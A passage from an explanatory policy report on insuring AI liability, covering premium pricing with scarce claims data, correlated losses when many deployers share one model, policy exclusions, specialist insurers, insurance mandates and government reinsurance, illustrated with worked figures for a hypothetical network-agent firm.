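Insurers also need courts to hold their clients liable, because a liability insurer charges only for losses that a client might have to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, uses this point to argue that insurance alone would not make AI companies bear the cost of accidents. If courts held the $5m firm liable for only one accident in four, the tests would lower a fair premium by about $0.4m instead of $1.5m. The firm would then skip the tests, because they cost $0.9m.

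### Pricing accidents that have hardly happened

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had AI-related losses, but many of those losses may have been small.

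Insurers can learn about fairly common risks quickly from claims records. If 100 similar network agents ran for a year without an accident, an insurer could be fairly confident that the yearly chance of an accident was nearer 1% than 4%, since at 4% all 100 would avoid one less than 2% of the time. But deployers may switch to a new model every few months, and the old model's record may be of little use in estimating the new model's risk. No record will be long enough for an insurer to price a disaster with a yearly chance of one in 10,000.

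Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk lacks data at first, and that insurers can attack a live AI system to find its faults far more cheaply than they could test a nuclear plant. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor. This was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. But reactors change much more slowly than AI models. Trout also found that insurers did badly with dangers they had not imagined, such as terrorism on the scale of 9/11 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic.

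Insurers charge more for a risk when they are unsure of it. People in the industry told Trout to expect premiums of 6–10% of the policy limit for catastrophic AI risks. At 6%, the firm's $50m policy would cost $3m, six times the fair premium for a tested agent. With the cost of the tests added, the firm would launch an agent only if it were worth more than $3.9m, although launching is efficient for any agent worth more than $1.4m.

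### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance companies can pay large claims because their clients rarely all have accidents in the same year. AI makes this less certain, since thousands of deployers may use the same model. Alan Lyons gives a smaller example in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). A badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could approve an entire faulty batch and lead to thousands of identical claims, where a human inspector's mistake might have led to one.

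Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 tested network agents for $50m each, and each has a 1% chance of an accident in any year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects ten a year and pays about $500m. More than 20 accidents will happen less than once in 500 years, so $1bn is nearly always enough. Suppose instead that all the agents use the same model, and the only danger is a faulty version that makes them all fail together once in a hundred years. The average cost is still $500m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $50bn in the year they fail.

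If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting money at risk, the necessary reserve adds $0.05m to each client's premium in the first case and $2.5m in the second.

| | Expected claims per client | Cost of the reserve per client | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are independent | $0.5m | $0.05m | $0.55m |
| All agents fail together | $0.5m | $2.5m | $3.0m |

Real deployers fall between these cases, because they use different models and many failures come from how a particular firm set up its system. But insurers worry about the second case. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could afford a $400m or $500m loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Even the whole industry would struggle to cover the largest disasters. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property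 and casualty insurers at about $1.1tn, little more than half of a $2tn loss.

An insurer could limit how many of its clients use the same model, or refuse to cover failures of the model itself. Refusing would protect the insurer but leave victims uncovered in the accident that a small deployer could least afford. Shared failures also weaken the link between the premium and the deployer's own care. A deployer's tests may not catch a fault in a version that the model provider releases a week later, so the provider may most need a reason to be careful.

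### Seeing how careful a client is

Cyber insurers have faced a similar problem. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that judging a client's security can take deep expertise and intrusive access to its systems. For years, insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. They now scan clients' systems for weaknesses, and many require multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs proof of identity besides a password.

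An external scan can find an unpatched server, but it cannot easily show whether a startup tested its agent on realistic copies of its clients' networks. To check that, an insurer would need access to the test results and enough expertise to understand them. Insurers would probably make that effort for a $2bn policy but not for thousands of small ones. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, insurers are left to price their own uncertainty because models lack independent evaluations.

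Insurers that cannot tell careful clients from careless ones also attract riskier clients. If half of all deployers tested their agents and the insurer charged everyone the average expected loss of $1.25m, the firms that tested would pay $0.75m more than their own expected loss, and many would leave the pool. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found more interest in AI cover among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious incidents. A legal duty to buy cover would keep careful firms in the pool but would not lower their premiums for being careful.

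### Exclusions and what they remove

For several years, ordinary business policies covered some AI losses because their wording did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

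| ISO form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

The first form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that produce text or code. Lawyers expect disputes over how far this wording reaches. If an engineer used a chatbot while designing a ladder that later collapsed and injured someone, the manufacturer and its insurer might disagree about whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

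These forms probably matter less to the network agent than to an AI product that could injure someone, because general liability policies offer little cover for purely financial losses. A software company would usually rely on its professional liability or cyber policy for those losses, but some insurers have narrowed these policies too. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, which covers faulty services. It removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

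The number of policies that contain such exclusions is less clear. According to LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to use them, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. But insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a regulator it had no plans to use its own. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover less visibly, for instance by changing a definition or adding a question to the application form.

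Marsh's executives have argued against broad exclusions, saying that AI is becoming part of so many ordinary activities that nobody could isolate its role in a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has a commercial interest in keeping AI covered, but the difficulty it describes is real.

### Who sells AI cover

A small group of insurers, by contrast, has begun to cover AI risk. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three specialised products. Munich Re covers promises about an AI system's performance. Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, requires continuing checks on the model's quality. Testudo, which launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Established insurers have also begun to state what they cover, and CFC has added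 AI explicitly to some of its technology, professional and cyber policies.

The known limits vary widely. *Silent AI Is Dead* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Beazley and QBE capped AI losses in cyber policies at around 10% of the policy limit. A $5m policy with that cap would pay about $0.5m towards the $50m accident. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, advertised cover of up to $50m when it launched in 2025. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, although another of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Trout thought insurers might provide at most $20bn to one company, and $300m is 1.5% of that.

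Low demand may be as much of an obstacle as low supply. Snape (2026) reports in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, expects businesses to hesitate over the cost until they see real losses. In Shavell's model, firms with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance, even after real losses, because they gain little from paying to protect strangers.

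### What happens when insurers withdraw

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worries that exclusions will hold back useful AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to build a strong AI insurance market, which he thinks would speed up adoption.

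The network agent example suggests that he is right about some firms but not others. The table assumes strict liability and compares no cover with full cover at a fair price from an insurer that verifies the tests.

| Firm | With full cover | Without cover |
|---|---|---|
| $50m in assets | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.4m | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.4m |
| $5m in assets and $200m of continuation value | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.4m | Tests, launches agents worth over $2.95m |
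| $5m in assets and no continuation value | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.4m, but buys cover only if the law requires it | Skips tests, launches agents worth over $0.2m |

If insurers stop covering AI risk, the choices of a rich, risk-neutral firm do not change. A startup with a valuable future becomes too cautious if rivals would take over its business after a failure. But the loss of cover does not restrain a startup with nothing to lose, which would not have bought cover anyway.

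Clients can change this result. Trout notes that large companies rarely buy from AI developers that lack general liability and cyber insurance. If these clients also insisted on AI cover, the third firm could not sell to them without it, and would be shut out of the market if insurers withdrew, however well it tested. But clients would mainly want a policy that protected themselves, and might not ask whether it also covered harm to strangers.

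If the law required AI deployers to carry insurance, a withdrawal of cover by insurers would amount to a ban on deployment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused $32.5bn of insured losses, insurers quickly limited or stopped their cover for terrorism. Trout recounts that large building projects stalled because banks would not lend without that cover. A government that made AI cover compulsory would therefore need a plan for what to do if insurers stopped offering it.

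### Insurers as private regulators

Trout hopes that insurers can help prevent accidents as well as pay claims. American car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for airbags, and insurers inspect nuclear plants. He asks when the benefits of such work outweigh moral hazard, and finds this most likely for catastrophes that would mostly harm people other than the company's customers.

He compares two possible laws. The worse one would make many developers and deployers carry about $100m of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would spread their attention over too many clients, exclude the worst disasters and learn the right price only as claims came in. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own, so no outsider would check their work.

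The better law would apply only to the few developers with the most advanced models. It would require at least about $2bn of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and would not accept cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the developer, if it insured only its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse limits much above $500m. He would therefore encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It could borrow the labs' engineers and would benefit from every accident it prevented. If the labs did not form one, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that no insurer will cover alone.

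In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, the cybersecurity scholar quoted earlier on the Tesla verdict, doubt that insurers will judge AI risks accurately or persuade clients to reduce them. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to work out which precautions prevent losses. A liability insurer can also save money without making anybody safer. After some data breaches, lawyers provided by insurers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report might help prove negligence. The client then learned less about how to prevent the next breach.

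Trout accepts that this happened. He proposes requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and making developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, so that they gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. He also argues that even a crude premium, based only on a company's size and industry, is useful because it rises as the company deploys more AI and so discourages excessive activity.

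That reply concedes much of what Schwarcz and Wolff say about care. In the network agent example, an insurer that could not verify tests stopped the firm from launching agents worth less than $2.0m, but the firm never ran the tests. Trout's stronger answer is that insurers can refuse to cover anyone who lacks a basic precaution, even if they cannot price small differences between clients. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication. This approach works only if someone knows which precautions matter, and nobody yet has as simple a rule for making an AI agent safe.

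The labs' growth has also changed what a $2bn mandate could do. Even at 10% of the limit, the premium would be $200m a year, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a discount for safer work would hardly affect the company's choices. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, because a lab could not operate without it. Trout's mutual would then act as a licensing body run by competitors, who would have reason to keep each other safe but also to keep each other out of the market. He notes that American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but would not let the mutual boycott a rival.

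Trout completed the research before joining AIUC, but his ties to the company are still a reason for caution because it would probably gain if more AI firms had to buy insurance. The same caution applies to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who founded AIUC.

### Paying twice for the same injury

Trout prefers strict liability, but Geistfeld argues that it could harm the people it is supposed to protect. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If AI companies become liable for every injury, they will buy liability insurance for some of the same losses and pass the cost on in their prices.

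Suppose an AI product causes $10 a year of injuries per customer, all covered by the customers' own insurance, and the maker rarely pays because negligence is hard to prove. Strict liability makes the maker more careful and cuts the injuries to $8. In the survey Shavell cites, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, so getting $8 to them through the courts would cost the maker about $19. Customers would gain $2 in safety but pay $11 for lawyers, administration and other expenses.

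The objection is strongest when the victims are also customers and have good insurance. Victims who are not customers do not pay the higher price, and many of their losses are uninsured. Parametrix estimated that cyber insurance would pay only 10–20% of what the 2024 CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies. Businesses shut down by a faulty network agent would probably be similarly underinsured, so liability would duplicate less of their existing coverage. Strict liability could be worth its cost even for insured customers if it prevented enough accidents. If it cut the injuries in the example to $4 instead of $8, customers would gain $6 in safety and pay about $5.50 for lawyers and administration.

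### Cover for the firms least able to pay

The mandate Trout prefers would apply to labs that can mostly pay a $2bn judgment themselves, not to the $5m firm. He would expect a broad insurance requirement for small deployers to achieve little, although inability to pay matters most for these firms.

The simplest remedy would be a modest legal minimum on what deployers must be able to pay. California already requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they could pay $5m, through insurance, a bond or their own assets. That is less than the reported settlement after Cruise's 2023 accident. For the network agent, the firm with $5m in assets would need $25m of cover to reach the $30m threshold at which a fair, verified premium would give it enough reason to test.

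With only $10m of cover, testing would lower the premium by $0.3m and the owners' other expected losses by $0.15m, which together are still only half the cost of the tests. The insurer could make the tests a condition of cover, but a competitor could win the client by dropping the condition and charging $0.3m more. A modest minimum level of cover would therefore work much better if the law, rather than each insurer, specified which tests a deployer had to run.

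Deployers could instead buy cover through their model provider. The provider could arrange one large policy and add a charge to each customer's bill, with the charge rising with the number of networks the customer's agent controls. The provider already sees much of what the agent does and is best placed to prevent a fault that hits every customer. Providers have also promised to protect customers before, at least against copyright claims. The main difficulty is cost, because a fair premium of $0.5m is more than the $0.3m that the $5m firm pays for its model, and a provider might prefer to drop such customers.

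Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes compulsory industry funds modelled on the mutual clubs that British shipowners began forming in 1855, when ordinary insurers would not cover their liability to other people. Twelve such clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share their largest claims. Afroze would start with separate pools for finance, health care and hiring. A company would have to join if it used AI enough, for instance to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, so the requirement would cover a tiny company with a widely used product.

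Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from members that had broken its rules. This would compensate the victims of a bankrupt deployer, but the threat of recovery would do little to deter a firm with $5m, so the pool would have to inspect members and adjust their contributions before any harm occurs, as the shipping clubs do. Trout thinks funds that charge everyone a flat fee create the worst moral hazard, and cites an American oil spill fund that relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel.

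These proposals come from researchers and have not been introduced as bills. The European Parliament went further in 2020, when it asked for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive, which on insurance would have required only a review of whether it was needed, and then withdrew it.

Insurance through model providers looks the most promising option for agents built on rented models, because it covers failures that affect many deployers at once as well as losses that would otherwise go unpaid. It would not suit deployers that run freely downloadable models on their own computers. For them, required tests and a modest insurance policy may be the most a government could enforce.

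### Governments as insurers of last resort

A government could cover the part of the risk that private insurers cannot. In the example with 1,000 agents that fail together, suppose private insurers pay the first $5bn and the government pays the other $45bn. The insurers then need a much smaller reserve, so each client's premium falls from $3.0m to $0.75m, including $0.45m to the government for its share of the risk. If the government charged nothing, the premium would be $0.30m. Clients would then pay less than the expected cost of the harm they cause, and some would launch agents that were not worth the risk.

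The United States has done something similar for terrorism since 2002. The government shares insurers' losses from a major attack and charges them nothing in advance. In a comment to the US Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommends a separate federal programme to reinsure cyber losses (FDD 2026). The design could also suit AI agents, because a fault in a shared model could hit many clients at once, as a faulty software update can. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes copying the terrorism programme's yearly exercise, in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. This would cost little and might reveal how many policies depend on the same model.

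For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that developers pay the government a fee each time they train a very large model. The fee would depend on a survey in which experts and developers estimate the danger. To encourage honesty, the government would reward answers that turned out to be more common than participants had predicted, and it could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

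The strongest argument for such a fee is that the government is already the insurer in practice. It could hardly refuse to help the victims of a huge disaster, so developers now get this protection free. Like a tax on pollution, a fee would also charge developers for the risk beforehand, so they would pay even for the risk of a catastrophe that left nobody alive to collect compensation.

The fee would depend on how likely a disaster is thought to be. If experts put the chance of a $2tn disaster at one in 10,000, the fee would be $200m, rising to $2bn if they put it at one in 1,000. Experts' estimates of some AI risks differ by far more than a factor of ten, and developers would lobby for the lower figure. The American government avoided this problem when it set fees for nuclear plants by basing them on a plant's maximum output, but this gave owners no reason to run the plant more safely.
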